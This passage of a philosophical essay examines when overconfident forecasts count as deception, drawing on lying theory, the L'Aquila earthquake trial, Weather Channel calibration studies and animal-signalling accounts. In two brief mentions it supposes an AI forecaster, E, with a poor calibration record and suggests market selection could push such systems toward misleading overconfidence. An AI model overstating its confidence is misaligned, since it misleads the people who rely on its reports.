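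In *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, Marsili replies to Krauss. Most philosophers who define lying want to capture what people ordinarily call a lie, and they treat why lying is wrong as a separate question. Krauss instead starts from what makes lying wrong. Marsili argues that this approach can't succeed if the definition leaves out some lies, because an account of what is wrong with all lies has to apply to all of them. Marsili also thinks that people have no firm intuition about whether the speaker at 0.51 is lying, as one would expect so close to the boundary.

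Marsili argues that lying is wrong because it breaks a norm of sincerity, and that the breach is more serious the surer liars are that their statement is false. Marsili still makes room for Krauss's idea, because most lies are also attempts to deceive, and these are worse the more damage the speaker expects them to do. On this combined view, a speaker can be to blame for being insincere, for trying to deceive, or for both.

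Even as a measure of deception, Krauss's condition needs revision. In Benton's first case, the speaker is trying to keep the hearer in error, which many philosophers count as deceiving. One could revise the condition by comparing the hearer's credence with what it would have been if the speaker had been honest, rather than with what it was before. A client whose credence is already 0.95 when A says "95%" is then worse off by about 0.12, because an honest "60%" would have lowered the expected score from 0.36 to 0.24. Mild exaggeration also counts as a harm under this comparison, though a smaller one.

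### Exaggerating again and again

These arguments concern a single statement. Over many statements, hearers can learn whom to trust, but this does not necessarily protect them best against the worst offenders. Trpin and colleagues describe a weatherman who knows that the chance of rain is 30% but forecasts rain so that he can have the golf course to himself. He is lying by Marsili's condition, yet his forecasts will be right about three times in ten, and he can excuse the rest by saying that the weather is hard to predict.

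They tested the idea with a computer simulation. A magician picks one of eleven coins and tosses it 500 times in front of a player. The coins look alike, but their chances of landing heads range from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. The player has to work out which coin it is. Before each toss, the magician, who knows the coin, predicts "heads" or "tails".

The player is a program that starts by treating all eleven coins as equally likely. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule twice in each round, once after the magician's prediction and again after the toss. How it uses the prediction depends on its trust in the magician, which is the number of correct predictions so far plus one, divided by the number of all predictions so far plus two. Trust starts at 0.5, where the player ignores the prediction, and rises to 0.8 if the first three predictions are correct. Below 0.5, the player treats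 a prediction of tails as evidence for heads.

In the simplest version, the magician always named the less likely side. When the lies were most blatant, with a coin that always landed heads and a magician who always said "tails", the player soon learned to assume the opposite. When the coin was fair, the player learned to ignore the magician. Averaged over 1,000 runs for each coin, the lies did the most damage when the coin landed on one side 70% or 80% of the time. This was still true when the researchers made the player trust the magician at first.

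A more relevant result for forecasters like A is that the magician did almost as much damage by always naming the *more* likely side of such a coin. This is overstatement, since the magician flatly says "heads" when the chance is only 70%, but it isn't lying by Marsili's condition. Trpin and colleagues conclude that people should flatly assert only what they are highly confident is true.

Part of the damage occurs because this player treats every prediction as new evidence about the coin, although a magician who says "tails" 500 times in a row reveals nothing new after the first toss. A shrewder player would notice this and stop listening, and players that ignored the magician usually ended up with more accurate beliefs. The player also sees at once whether each prediction was right, while the bridge client has to wait until June. The simulation therefore gives reason to suspect that people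 find moderate exaggeration hard to correct for, but it doesn't measure how badly real clients do.

### Whether knowing exaggeration proves intent

A knows the 95% is too high. Whether A is deceiving the client depends first on whether changing someone's credence can count as deceiving them, because the client may already have believed the bridge would open. Marsili gives the example of Luca, who wants to steal Pietro's winning lottery ticket. Luca says he thinks Pietro has the wrong address for claiming the prize. He doesn't want Pietro to believe this, only to become unsure enough to go out and check, leaving the ticket behind. The philosopher Roy Sorensen argued that lies of this kind aren't meant to deceive. Marsili and Krauss both side with his critics, who hold that making someone more confident of a falsehood is enough to deceive them. If they are right, A can deceive a client whose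 credence rises only from 0.8 to 0.95.

Someone can knowingly overstate a forecast without intending to deceive, because an insincere statement can be meant to make the hearer's credence more accurate. In Krauss's example, a speaker has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and knows that the hearer's is 0.9. The speaker says that the claim is false, knowing that the hearer has strong evidence and won't drop much below 0.6. Exaggeration can serve the same purpose, as when A says "95%" to the client who discounts every forecast and will settle on about 60%.

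More commonly, the speaker expects the hearer to accept the number. A speaker who exaggerates as much as A then also expects the hearer to end up worse informed, but expecting this isn't the same as aiming at it. Wiegmann and Rutschmann (2020), in *Intending to deceive versus deceiving intentionally in indifferent lies*, draw a similar distinction for speakers who don't care whether anyone believes them. They agree with Krstić that such speakers deceive intentionally, but deny that the speakers *intend to deceive*. By this distinction, the A who merely obeys an employer but expects the client to believe the number deceives the client intentionally, but only the A who is selling land also intends to deceive.

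Knowing exaggeration is therefore strong evidence of an intent to deceive, but not proof. Proving that A intentionally deceived the client, in the broader sense, also requires showing that A expected the client to rely on the figure. Proving that A aimed to deceive requires showing that A's plan depended on that reliance. American fraud law requires less on this point. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of that law, counts a misrepresentation as fraudulent if the speaker lacks the confidence expressed.

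All of this assumes that A's private estimate of 60% is known, but in practice the client sees only the 95%. An email in which A gives a colleague the lower figure would expose the exaggeration, and a bet A placed against the bridge might too. A's past results would be weaker evidence. If only 60% of the events that A calls 95% likely happen, A may be exaggerating, or may be sincere but have poor judgment.

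## Inaccurate confidence: failed forecasts and poor calibration

A's client can see that the bridge is still closed but not what A believes. Someone who cares mainly about what happens to the client might therefore ignore the speaker's beliefs and intentions, and call a forecast deceptive when the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy is large enough. Measuring that gap in a single forecast gives very different results from measuring it over a long record.

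### One failed forecast

If a single miss makes a forecast deceptive, careful forecasters regularly deceive people. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster calls 20 independent events 95% likely. The chance that all 20 happen is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the forecaster has about a 64% chance of missing at least once. More skill wouldn't fix this, because if events called 95% likely always happened, the forecasts would be underconfident.

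The same rule is also too lenient on A. If the bridge had opened on time, as A thought it probably would, the forecast would have been correct and A's exaggeration would not have counted as deceptive.

A miss is still some evidence. Suppose a client knows that a forecaster is either like C, who misses 5% of the time at this level of confidence, or like D, who misses 30% of the time. A miss is six times likelier from D. If the client starts with a 5% suspicion that the forecaster is like D, Bayes' rule raises it to

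(0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.24.

The client should be warier but should still think the forecaster is probably like C. A second independent miss would raise the suspicion that the forecaster is like D to about 65%. A hit instead of the first miss would have lowered it only from 5% to 3.7%, because D is right most of the time too.

People tend to make too much of a bad outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave students descriptions of decisions and their outcomes. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students knew everything relevant that the physician knew, yet they rated the physician's thinking as better when the patient survived than when the patient died. Students who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't affect such ratings. A client who calls C a fraud because the bridge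 didn't open is making a similar mistake.

### The L'Aquila trial

Italian courts spent years considering a reassurance about earthquake risk that proved wrong. In early 2009, small earthquakes repeatedly shook L'Aquila, and Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, alarmed residents by predicting large ones from radon measurements. At least two of his predictions were false alarms. On March 31, the day after a magnitude 4.0 tremor, a group of experts met in the town to assess the risk.

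Shortly before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, recorded a television interview. According to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*, he said scientists had told him "there is no danger because there is an ongoing discharge of energy". A transcript in *Deciding (or not) on the acceptable level of seismic risk* (Di Bucci, Dolce and Savadori, 2019) shows that he also told residents to stay alert. Viewers saw the interview after the meeting, and nobody told them he had recorded it beforehand. On April 6, an earthquake killed 309 people.

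In October 2012, a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter over the L'Aquila earthquake and sentenced each of them to six years in prison. In *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial*, Scotti went through the judge's almost 1,000 pages of reasons and found that he faulted the defendants for assessing the risk carelessly and for conveying certainty that no strong earthquake was coming. Many scientists thought he was punishing them for failing to predict the earthquake, but he accepted that it was unpredictable. He reasoned that, for the same reason, nobody could have predicted that there would be no earthquake.

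He also examined whether the reassurance had influenced each victim's behaviour. Relatives described what the victims had done during earlier tremors, what they knew of the meeting, and how they behaved afterwards. He held the defendants responsible for the deaths of 29 people who would normally have left their homes but stayed inside. He excluded other deaths, such as that of an elderly woman whose roof collapsed before she could reach the door.

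An appeals court cleared the six experts in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, for 13 of the 29 deaths. The appeal judges thought the first judge should have measured the experts against the science of the time, which gave no reason to think the tremors had raised the risk. They cited testimony that only 0.1% to 0.3% of such series of tremors in Italy over the previous 30 years had come before an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more. The Supreme Court upheld the outcome in November 2015 and rejected every appeal against the acquittals, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court* by INGV, the Italian geophysics institute where two of the experts had worked.

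On those figures, an expert could have forecast a 99.7% chance that no strong earthquake would follow the tremors. That forecast would have been well supported, and one earthquake would not have refuted it. The experts' message was that the chance had neither risen nor fallen, and a prosecutor at the Supreme Court called this message neutral. De Bernardinis went further, saying that there was no danger and that the tremors were a favorable sign. The evidence did not support these claims when he recorded them, regardless of whether an earthquake followed.

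Di Bucci and her co-authors (among them Mauro Dolce, one of the acquitted experts) blame the first verdict partly on hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was easy to foresee. Hindsight bias may explain the public anger at the experts, but it is a weaker defense of De Bernardinis, because a seismologist could have pointed out his mistake the same evening.

None of these courts had to decide whether anyone meant to deceive the public, because the charge was negligence. Rosen (2014) does report some evidence about motive, a wiretap that implicated De Bernardinis's superior, Guido Bertolaso, in spreading the idea about energy and in calling the meeting as a "media move" to calm people. But an official who wants to calm people may also believe they have nothing to fear.

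It is also uncertain whom the reassurance misled. ANSA's *Court rules 7 victims at fault over earthquake deaths* (2024) reports that, in a later civil case over the deaths of seven students, an appeals court held that the prime minister's office was not to blame and pointed to the victims' own imprudence. L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake* adds that the judges found no certain evidence that the reassurances had influenced what the students did.

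The case shows a weakness in measuring deception by the size of the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. If the true chance of a strong earthquake was 0.3%, saying "no danger" understated it by 0.003 and worsened the expected Brier score by only 0.003², or 0.000009. A statement with an error that small can still persuade someone to sleep indoors. Lucy Jones, a science adviser at the US Geological Survey, approved of the acquittals but told Physics World, in *L'Aquila verdict quashed*, that "a technically correct prediction that is not used correctly is not a good prediction".

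### A poor record

Clients who count a forecaster's misses have much better evidence than clients who remember only one. Suppose that six of D's last 20 forecasts at 95% failed, which is what one would expect from D. For a calibrated forecaster, the probability of exactly six misses is

38,760 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.0003,

where 38,760 is the number of ways to choose which six forecasts fail. Including even worse records barely changes the figure. For someone like D the probability is about 0.19, roughly 650 times higher. A client who began with a 5% suspicion should now be about 97% sure that the forecaster is like D and not like C. The same calculation applies to E, the AI system with D's record.

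It assumes that the forecasts are independent. If one steelworkers' strike delayed all six bridges, the six misses count as only one piece of bad luck. It also assumes that the client didn't pick D out because of the bad record. Among 10,000 perfectly calibrated forecasters, about three would miss six or more times in 20 by chance, and a newspaper searching for bad records would find them.

With these precautions, the record shows overconfidence but, like A's past results, doesn't show its cause. A forecaster with D's record might be exaggerating, relying on rumors that turn out to be right 70% of the time, or studying every bridge closely and misjudging how much the studies prove.

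### Why weather forecasters overstated rain

The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, gives a probability of rain for each day on its website, and some of these forecasts were poorly calibrated. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared about 169,000 of them with the rain recorded near 42 places over 14 months. When the company gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Bad luck can't explain the gap, because with 4,930 such forecasts, a calibrated forecaster would almost always see rain between 18.5% and 21.5% of the time. Most of the same-day forecasts of 40% or more were about right.

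The company understated the chance of dry weather. When it forecast a 20% chance of rain, and so an 80% chance of a dry day, the day was dry 94.5% of the time. Understatement can mislead people too, for example by making them cancel a picnic.

One explanation is that The Weather Channel exaggerated on purpose. Eric Floehr, whose firm ForecastWatch checks forecasts, found that The Weather Channel and its competitor AccuWeather regularly overstated the chance of rain, while the government's National Weather Service was more accurate. *Best Sellers* (2019), on ForecastWatch's website, calls this a "deliberate exaggeration" that protects commercial forecasters from annoyed viewers. Nate Silver, who used Floehr's findings in *The Signal and the Noise*, explained that people forgive a sunny day when the forecast was for rain, but if it rains unexpectedly, "they curse the weatherman for ruining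 their picnic" (quoted in Gizmodo's *Why do we force weather forecasters to lie to us*). Silver was less sure than Floehr's firm about the motive, calling the forecasts biased, "and probably deliberately so", in a passage that a reader copied out on the economics site Econlib.

Bickel and Kim, who consulted a meteorologist at the company, suggest a more mundane explanation. Staff adjusted the probabilities only indirectly, by changing a description, such as "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". Software then changed the underlying numbers as little as possible to match. The cutoff for a dry forecast was 29%, so the software seems to have treated all lower probabilities as nearly equivalent. If this is right, thousands of overstated forecasts may have come from a tool that nobody designed to exaggerate. Both explanations could be partly true, since a company whose viewers prefer the result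 has little reason to fix the tool.

The company did distort some forecasts on purpose. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) reports that it avoided saying 50% because it believed people would think it didn't know. The data showed that 50% forecasts were missing, but not why.

That later study covered almost 13 million forecasts from three providers between 2008 and 2010. By then, The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts for the warmer months overstated the chance of rain by an average of 0.6 percentage points, compared with 6.4 in the earlier study. The National Weather Service, which had no advertisers, understated the chance of rain. Its three-day forecasts for those months averaged 15.8%, but it rained 21.9% of the time. Part of this gap may be an artifact, because the agency usually left very low probabilities off its web page and the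 researchers counted them as zero.

### When the record can't settle the matter

Unlike weather forecasters, most forecasters don't make thousands of forecasts and learn the results within days. If D had made only five forecasts, there would be a 17% chance that all five had come true, in which case D would look better than C often does. Mild overconfidence is even harder to detect. If events that a forecaster calls 95% likely happen 90% of the time, the test that Bickel and Kim used would detect the shortfall only after about 126 forecasts, which could take an expert on bridges a whole career.

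A good record on some questions may not carry over to others. The Weather Channel's 60% forecasts were reliable for the same day but poor for eight days ahead, when the staff rarely corrected the computer's output. D's clients might find that D's misses were all about tunnels. A forecaster can also improve a record by choosing which questions to answer. If D added five forecasts of certain events for every forecast about a bridge, and called each event "95% likely", then on average 5.7 out of six forecasts, or exactly 95%, would come true. D would look perfectly calibrated, but the bridge forecasts would be no more accurate than before.

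Some forecasts can't be checked in time to help anyone, such as an engineer's claim that a bridge has a 95% chance of standing for a century. De Bernardinis recalled in his interview that the strongest earthquakes in his region dated from the 1600s or 1700s, so a record of forecasts about such earthquakes would take many lifetimes to build. Clients can look at the engineer's short-term forecasts instead, if they assume that someone who judges next year well also judges the next century well. They can also ask what evidence the engineer has, but then they are judging the forecast by its evidence rather than by the gap between confidence and accuracy.

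### The case for counting the gap alone

Clients have good reason to care about the gap whatever its cause. If three forecasters share D's record, but one is lying, one is careless and one is honestly mistaken, their clients all end up with a credence of 0.95 in events that happen 70% of the time. They all lose the same amount of accuracy, (0.95 − 0.70)² or 0.0625 per forecast on the Brier score, and they sign the same bad leases. If deception is bad because of what it does to the hearer, the three clients have the same complaint. Clients can also apply a rule about records, since they can count misses but can't observe intent. Such a rule gives forecasters a reason to check their own accuracy, whereas under a rule about intent they can be better off not checking.

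Experiments suggest that hearers need this protection. *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and Hastie, 2007) reports two experiments in which people judged witnesses who made an error. Witnesses lost more credibility if they had been confident about the error, and afterwards the less confident witnesses could seem more credible than the confident ones. But in *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), when information about advisers' accuracy was unavailable or cost money, confident advisers were more persuasive whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying an adviser's record the more confident the adviser sounded. D's clients, who pay for certainty and don't track D's accuracy, are in the same position.

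These arguments show that a poor record misleads people, but not that it makes a forecaster deceptive, and some cases count against that. A forecaster might believe each event is 60% likely but say 95% to win business, and the events might happen to come true 95% of the time. Every forecast is then insincere, yet the stated forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Anyone who looks only at the gap between stated confidence and accuracy must say that nothing is wrong.

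The opposite case is a forecaster with D's record who prints it beside every forecast: "Of the events I call 95% likely, 70% happen." The gap is just as large, but a client who reads the notice can treat 95% as 70% and will not be misled. Bickel and his co-authors published results that let users correct rain forecasts in a similar way, though they doubted that many users would know how.

The cause of the gap also affects what a client should do after discovering it. If D is honestly overconfident, the client can correct D's numbers and keep trusting what D says about the builder's schedule and the inspectors' reports. If D has been lying about the numbers, the client has reason to doubt those other statements too.

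## Deception without intent: function and benefit

D's overconfidence might be a lie, an honest mistake, or a habit that lasts because it misleads clients. They pay D for sounding sure, which could sustain the habit even if nobody planned it that way. Many animals mislead others without planning to. Male fireflies of the genus *Photinus* flash as they fly, and a female on the ground who is ready to mate flashes back. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, copy her reply and eat the males that come down to mate.

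A firefly that uses mimicry presumably has no intentions about what other fireflies believe, so by Carson's and Mahon's definitions she doesn't deceive them. Yet biologists regard such mimicry as a core example of deception, as Birch (2019) points out in *Altruistic Deception*. If they are right, something other than intent must separate deceiving from misleading by accident.

### Benefit in place of intent

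The philosopher Brian Skyrms used the sender's benefit to distinguish deceptive signals from merely misleading ones. In his 2010 book *Signals*, he called a signal misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state of the world or raises the probability of a false one. A misleading signal is deceptive if senders use it systematically and benefit from it at the receiver's expense, though Skyrms did not think the clause about the receiver's expense mattered much. The receiver needs no beliefs, because the probabilities depend only on how often each signal accompanies each state. Fallis and Lewis quote and criticize this definition in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*.

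Benefit has the role that intent had in the traditional definition. If misleading others brings a benefit, natural selection or learning will make it more common, so it doesn't recur by accident. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* explains that a "reward" in this sense is whatever makes a behavior happen more often, whether or not it pleases anyone. A firefly that once gave the wrong flash through some quirk of its nerves, and gained nothing, would have misled a male without deceiving him.

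Skyrms judged whether a sender benefits by comparing what she gets with what she would have got if the receiver had known the truth. Fallis and Lewis think this test counts too many signals as beneficial. In one of their examples, a sender gets 4 points by misleading the receiver and would have got 0 if he had known the truth. But she would have got 12 from a signal that told him nothing, so natural selection would make the misleading signal rarer. Fallis and Lewis instead require a benefit that explains why the signal keeps occurring, though they admit that they can't yet say exactly when a benefit explains this. They don't require harm to the receiver, since people tell white lies for the hearer's good.

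### When a false possibility becomes more likely

Fallis and Lewis also reject Skyrms's test for whether a signal misleads. They take one of his own examples and add a story about an imaginary species. The species has three equally common types of female, and a male must choose where to mate without knowing which type he has met. The table shows the female's payoff first and the male's second.

| Type of female | Dry land | Water | Beach |
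|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose that terrestrial and amphibious females share one signal and aquatic females use another. When an amphibious female gives the shared signal, the male can rule out "aquatic". The probability that she is amphibious rises from 1/3 to 1/2, but so does the probability that she is terrestrial, which is false. His best choice is the beach, which guarantees him 8, while guessing between land and water would bring him 5 on average. She gets 10 and he gets 8, whereas she would have got 2 and he would have got 10 if he had known her type, so she has deceived him by Skyrms's definition.

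Fallis and Lewis reply with the example of a shell game. A ball is under one of three cups, and you lift the third cup and find nothing. The probability that the ball is under each of the other two cups rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those cups is also empty, so the probability has risen for a false possibility, but you have not been misled, because you now know one place where the ball isn't.

A scoring rule gives the same result. Brier's original formula adds up the squared distances for every possibility. Before the signal, the male's score is

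(1 − 1/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/3,

and afterwards it is

(1 − 1/2)² + (1/2)² + 0² = 1/2.

A lower score is more accurate, so the signal has left the male better informed. Fallis and Lewis report that this holds on every measure of accuracy that philosophers have proposed. In their view, a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall, so the amphibious female has withheld information from the male without misleading him.

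If terrestrial females gave a signal 7/9 of the time and amphibious females gave it 2/9 of the time, a male who received it from an amphibious female would assign a probability of only 2/9 to her being amphibious. His inaccuracy score would worsen from 0.67 to 1.21. Fallis and Lewis count this as deception because the signal makes him less accurate and she can't do better by changing her behavior.

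The difference between the two tests matters for any forecast with more than two possible outcomes. Suppose a client thinks a bridge is equally likely to open in May, June or July. A forecaster learns that July is impossible and says "50% May, 50% June", and the bridge opens in June. The forecast was honest and useful, but it raised the client's probability for May from a third to a half, so it was misleading by Skyrms's test. Ruling out some outcomes nearly always raises the probability of others that don't happen.

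The tests agree when there are only two outcomes, because raising the probability of "yes" lowers the probability of "no" by the same amount. If a forecast raises a client's probability that the bridge will open from 0.5 to 0.95 and the bridge stays shut, the forecast misled the client about the bridge by either test, even if it came from C. These accounts therefore need their other conditions to avoid classifying C as a deceiver.

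Scoring rules can also give conflicting results, which is one of Birch's objections to using them. A reader's comment on *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* gives an example. Suppose 49% of strangers are good and truthful, 49% are evil and truthful, and 2% are evil liars. You ask an evil liar whether he is good, and he says yes. His answer rules out the evil truthful people, so the probability that he is an evil liar rises from 2% to about 4%. A logarithmic score therefore improves, because it depends only on the probability assigned to the truth. But the probability that he is good rises from 49% to 96%, and the Brier score worsens from 1.44 to 1.85. The Brier score matches the ordinary judgment that he has misled you.

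Fireflies raise a similar difficulty once males have adapted to the mimics. In the forum post's example, there is a 1/3 chance that a mate is nearby, a 1/6 chance of a predator and a 1/2 chance of nothing. At first only mates flash, so males respond to every flash as if it came from a mate. When the first predators copy the flash, the probability a male assigns to a predator falls from 1/6 to 0, even though one is there. If males adapt until their responses reflect the true odds, a flash means a 2/3 chance of a mate and a 1/3 chance of a predator. The predator's flash now raises the probability of a predator from 1/6 to 1/3, so it leaves the male better informed, though he may still fly down and be eaten.

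In their first paper, Fallis and Lewis accepted that such a firefly is sneaky but no longer deceptive. Birch objected that this departs too far from how biologists use the word. Fallis and Lewis changed their verdict in *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021), which offers a new account of what signals mean. Under that account, the mimic does mislead the male.

### Exploitation and function

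Birch's own definition requires neither a loss of accuracy overall nor a benefit to the sender. A signal is deceptive in a given situation if and only if it meets four conditions:

1. The signal makes the receiver behave in a certain way.
2. The receiver responds this way because the behavior is useful in some *other* situation, which the signal makes more probable, and not because it is useful in the actual one.
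3. The sender gives the signal as part of a strategy, meaning a pattern of behavior that can pass from one generation to the next.
4. Natural selection has preserved the strategy at least partly because of the payoffs from the receiver's behavior in the actual situation.

The male firefly descends because descending is useful when a mate is waiting, and the predator's strategy survives because he also descends when the predator is waiting instead. By contrast, the male on the beach goes there because the beach suits both types that the signal leaves open, so nobody is exploiting a response that is useful in a different situation.

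The payoffs in the fourth condition can go to the receiver. Birch's example is the pied babbler, a bird of southern Africa. Adults make a purring call when they bring food, and the young learn to approach it. After an alarm, adults make the same call without food, and the young follow them away from the predator. Birch regards this as a plausible animal counterpart to a white lie.

Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, replace intent with function. They call something deceptive if and only if its function is to cause misinformation, or to keep someone from acquiring information, and it succeeds. A thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. An intention can also give something a function, so the definition covers ordinary lies as well as deception by fireflies. When Bill Clinton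 denied having had sexual relations with "that woman", his words had the function of misleading people because he intended them to.

Function also separates deception from error. A capuchin monkey that mistakenly thinks it has seen a predator may give a false alarm that misleads the group. But monkeys have alarm calls because the calls were right often enough, so misleading others isn't the calls' function.

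Birch objected that this definition could make honest but ambiguous signals deceptive. An animal with too few signals may have to use one for two situations, and by Skyrms's test that signal always causes some misinformation. Artiga and Paternotte (2023) answer in *Deception as Mimicry* that the function must be to cause a false representation of the world by partly copying something else, so hiding the truth is no longer enough. They note that a false forecast may only make people more confident of something they already believed. They suggest that raising the probability of a false representation might suffice, but leave the question open. A client whose credence is too high may have no outright false belief about the bridge, so D can be deceptive about it only if raising that probability is enough.

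### From fireflies to job candidates

Krstić applies the idea of function to people in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024). He calls people *deceptive* if the function of their behavior is to mislead, and *deceitful* if they intend to mislead. The function of a behavior is whatever it did in the past that helped it spread or persist. A behavior can acquire a function through learning as well as evolution, because people repeat what has worked.

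One of Krstić's examples is Penniless, who has spent years looking for an academic job and has lost faith in his research. Advisers tell candidates like him to act like calm, confident professionals at interviews instead of being themselves, and Penniless does so. He wants only the job, just as the predatory firefly wants only food. But the act works by giving the committee a false impression, and candidates keep using it because committees hire people who make that impression. By Krstić's definitions, Penniless is deceptive but need not be deceitful.

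One could object that everyone knows interviews are performances. Krstić replies that poker players also expect bluffs and are still deceived. One could also object that Penniless must realize he will mislead the committee, and so at least obliquely intends to. Krstić grants that some candidates realize this but thinks others never consider it.

A case from Renaissance Venice avoids that objection. Women there used belladonna extract to enlarge their pupils because people found large pupils beautiful. Modern research suggests that large pupils are attractive partly because pupils widen during sexual arousal. If so, the extract worked by creating a false impression of arousal, which the women could not have intended unless they knew about this effect. Krstić concludes that they were deceptive, though apparently blameless.

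Someone who accepts the traditional definition can reply that these women misled their admirers without deceiving them. Krstić considers a related charge, that his argument is circular because he uses the examples to support his theory and the theory to show that the examples involve deception. He replies that the rival accounts of animal deception give the same verdicts. By Skyrms's conditions, for instance, Penniless sends a misleading signal and systematically benefits from it, and by Birch's he exploits the committee's habit of hiring confident people.

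This reply shows that the verdicts don't depend on Krstić's theory, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that theories designed for animals should settle what counts as deception in people. Krstić has some independent support, since people often feel tricked when they discover such an act, even if nobody meant to trick them. But they may also feel tricked by an honest mistake, so the feeling alone can't show that they were deceived. A better reason to accept his view is that it explains why Penniless's act differs from Mele's mistake about the keys. Penniless's act works because the committee believes something false, whereas Mele gained nothing from his son's false belief. *Deception and Self-Deception* (Krstić, 2025) extends the theory to people who deceive themselves.

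### Fair arrangements that mislead

In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez treats the sender and receiver as jointly building a communication channel, like engineers who must satisfy two users with different needs. He returns to Skyrms's example of the three types of female. If the terrestrial and amphibious females always share a signal, females average 10 points and males 8.67. If males can always choose the place that suits them best, males average 10 and females only 4.67. The fairest arrangement may be halfway between, where females average 7.33 and males 9.33.

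One way to reach that compromise is for terrestrial females to use a "beach" signal 70% of the time and amphibious females to use it 30% of the time. The rest of the time, their signals send the male where he would prefer to go. When an amphibious female uses the "beach" signal, the probability that she is amphibious falls from 1/3 to 0.3, and the probability that she is terrestrial rises to 0.7. Her payoff is 10 instead of 2. This is deception by Skyrms's definition, and Martínez shows that the signal is also misleading by Fallis and Lewis's test. So a signal can be deceptive even when it is part of an arrangement that is fair to both sides.

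Martínez does not reject Skyrms's definition because of this. He objects to describing the sender as manipulating the receiver, since the male could equally be said to manipulate the female by refusing to go to the beach. The forum post *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"* replies that we can still distinguish signals designed to reflect the world from signals designed to control what others do. A fair arrangement also seems compatible with some deception. Two friends who tell each other the same number of white lies may both be content with the friendship, but each still deceives the other.

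Martínez's emphasis on the whole system is more helpful when clients have learned to read D's "95%" as about 70%. The clients and D then share a code, and the number misleads only a newcomer who takes it literally.

### What C's and D's clients pay for

The animal examples assume that the sender knows the true state, but no forecaster knows whether the bridge will open. Some of the definitions are therefore unfair to C if applied literally. Suppose C earns a commission on leases near the bridge. When the bridge stays shut, C keeps money that a client who knew the truth would never have paid, so C benefits from the miss by Skyrms's comparison. But C could not have told the client what would happen. It makes more sense to ask whether the forecast misled the client about how often such events happen given evidence like C's.

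C's forecast did not, because C is well calibrated. Clients have reason to keep hiring C because the forecasts are reliable, so C's occasional misses are like the monkey's honest false alarms. Whatever happens to the bridge, C is not deceptive under any of the four accounts.

D's clients *are* misled, since they expect 95% and get 70%. They may choose D over more cautious forecasters because they think D knows more, and would hire C if they knew the record. In that case, D's confidence earns money by misleading people. If that money is what keeps D saying "95%", misleading is the function of D's confidence, and D is deceptive without being deceitful, like Penniless.

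Clients may instead enjoy D's manner, as people enjoy a confident sports pundit, and be willing to pay as much even if they knew D's record. Some may still sign bad leases because they take the number literally, but D's income doesn't depend on their mistake. Misleading them is then a side effect, as the thumping of a heart is a side effect of its pumping, and D is not deceptive. The table compares these verdicts with those of the intent requirement and of a rule based only on the forecaster's record.

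| What deception requires | C | D, if the confidence persists because it misleads | D, if clients just like the manner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to deceive | Not deceptive | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |
| Misleading that persists through benefit, exploitation or function | Not deceptive | Deceptive | Not deceptive |
| A large enough gap in the record | Not deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive |

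The middle column shows why the functional accounts do not require intent, since D sincerely believes the 95% figure. Under these accounts, a gap between stated confidence and accuracy is also not enough, as the last column shows, because the same record, with the same bad leases, can be deceptive or not depending on what sustains it.

The two explanations are harder to separate in practice than in the table. Suppose clients say they like D because the forecasts are reassuring. If they are reassured because they believe the bridge will almost certainly open, their comfort depends on misplaced confidence, and they are paying to be misled. The last column clearly fits only clients who would enjoy the forecast without relying on the number.

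D could test this by printing the 70% record beside every forecast. If most clients left, that would suggest D's income had depended on clients not knowing the record. The evidence would be imperfect, because a function depends on what sustained the habit in the past, and today's clients may want different things from earlier ones. The experiments by Sah, Moore and MacCoun on confident advisers give some support to the first explanation, but they don't show what D's clients would do.

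D may also have been overconfident since childhood and might say "95%" even if nobody paid. Fees then don't explain why D has the habit, but they may explain why forecasters like D dominate the business. Suppose ten forecasters have the same evidence, and five say "95%" while five say "70%". If clients mistake confidence for knowledge and hire only the first five, the others will eventually find different work. Overconfidence will have spread through the profession because it misleads clients, even though nobody changed their mind or planned to mislead anyone. A similar process could shape E if customers' choices determined which AI systems stayed on the market.

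A misleading statement may benefit its source, but that doesn't prove it persists because of the benefit. If managers at The Weather Channel kept overstating the chance of rain because doing so pleased viewers, the exaggeration had the function of misleading those viewers. If it came only from the software that Bickel and Kim described, and would have continued whatever viewers thought, the benefit to the company was accidental and the exaggeration had no such function.

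Even if D is deceptive, D may not be to blame. Krstić thinks people can be at fault for deception they didn't intend, but he excuses those who could not have been expected to notice it. That excuse covers the Venetian women, who had no way to discover why large pupils were attractive, but it seems not to cover D, because D could have counted the misses.

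## Self-deceived forecasters

D could have counted the misses, but has a reason not to. Clients pay D for sounding sure, and it is easier to sound sure when you feel sure. A forecaster in that position may come to believe an inflated probability because the belief is profitable. The forecaster isn't lying, since the belief is sincere, but calling the error an "honest mistake" seems too generous.

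### The paradox of deceiving oneself

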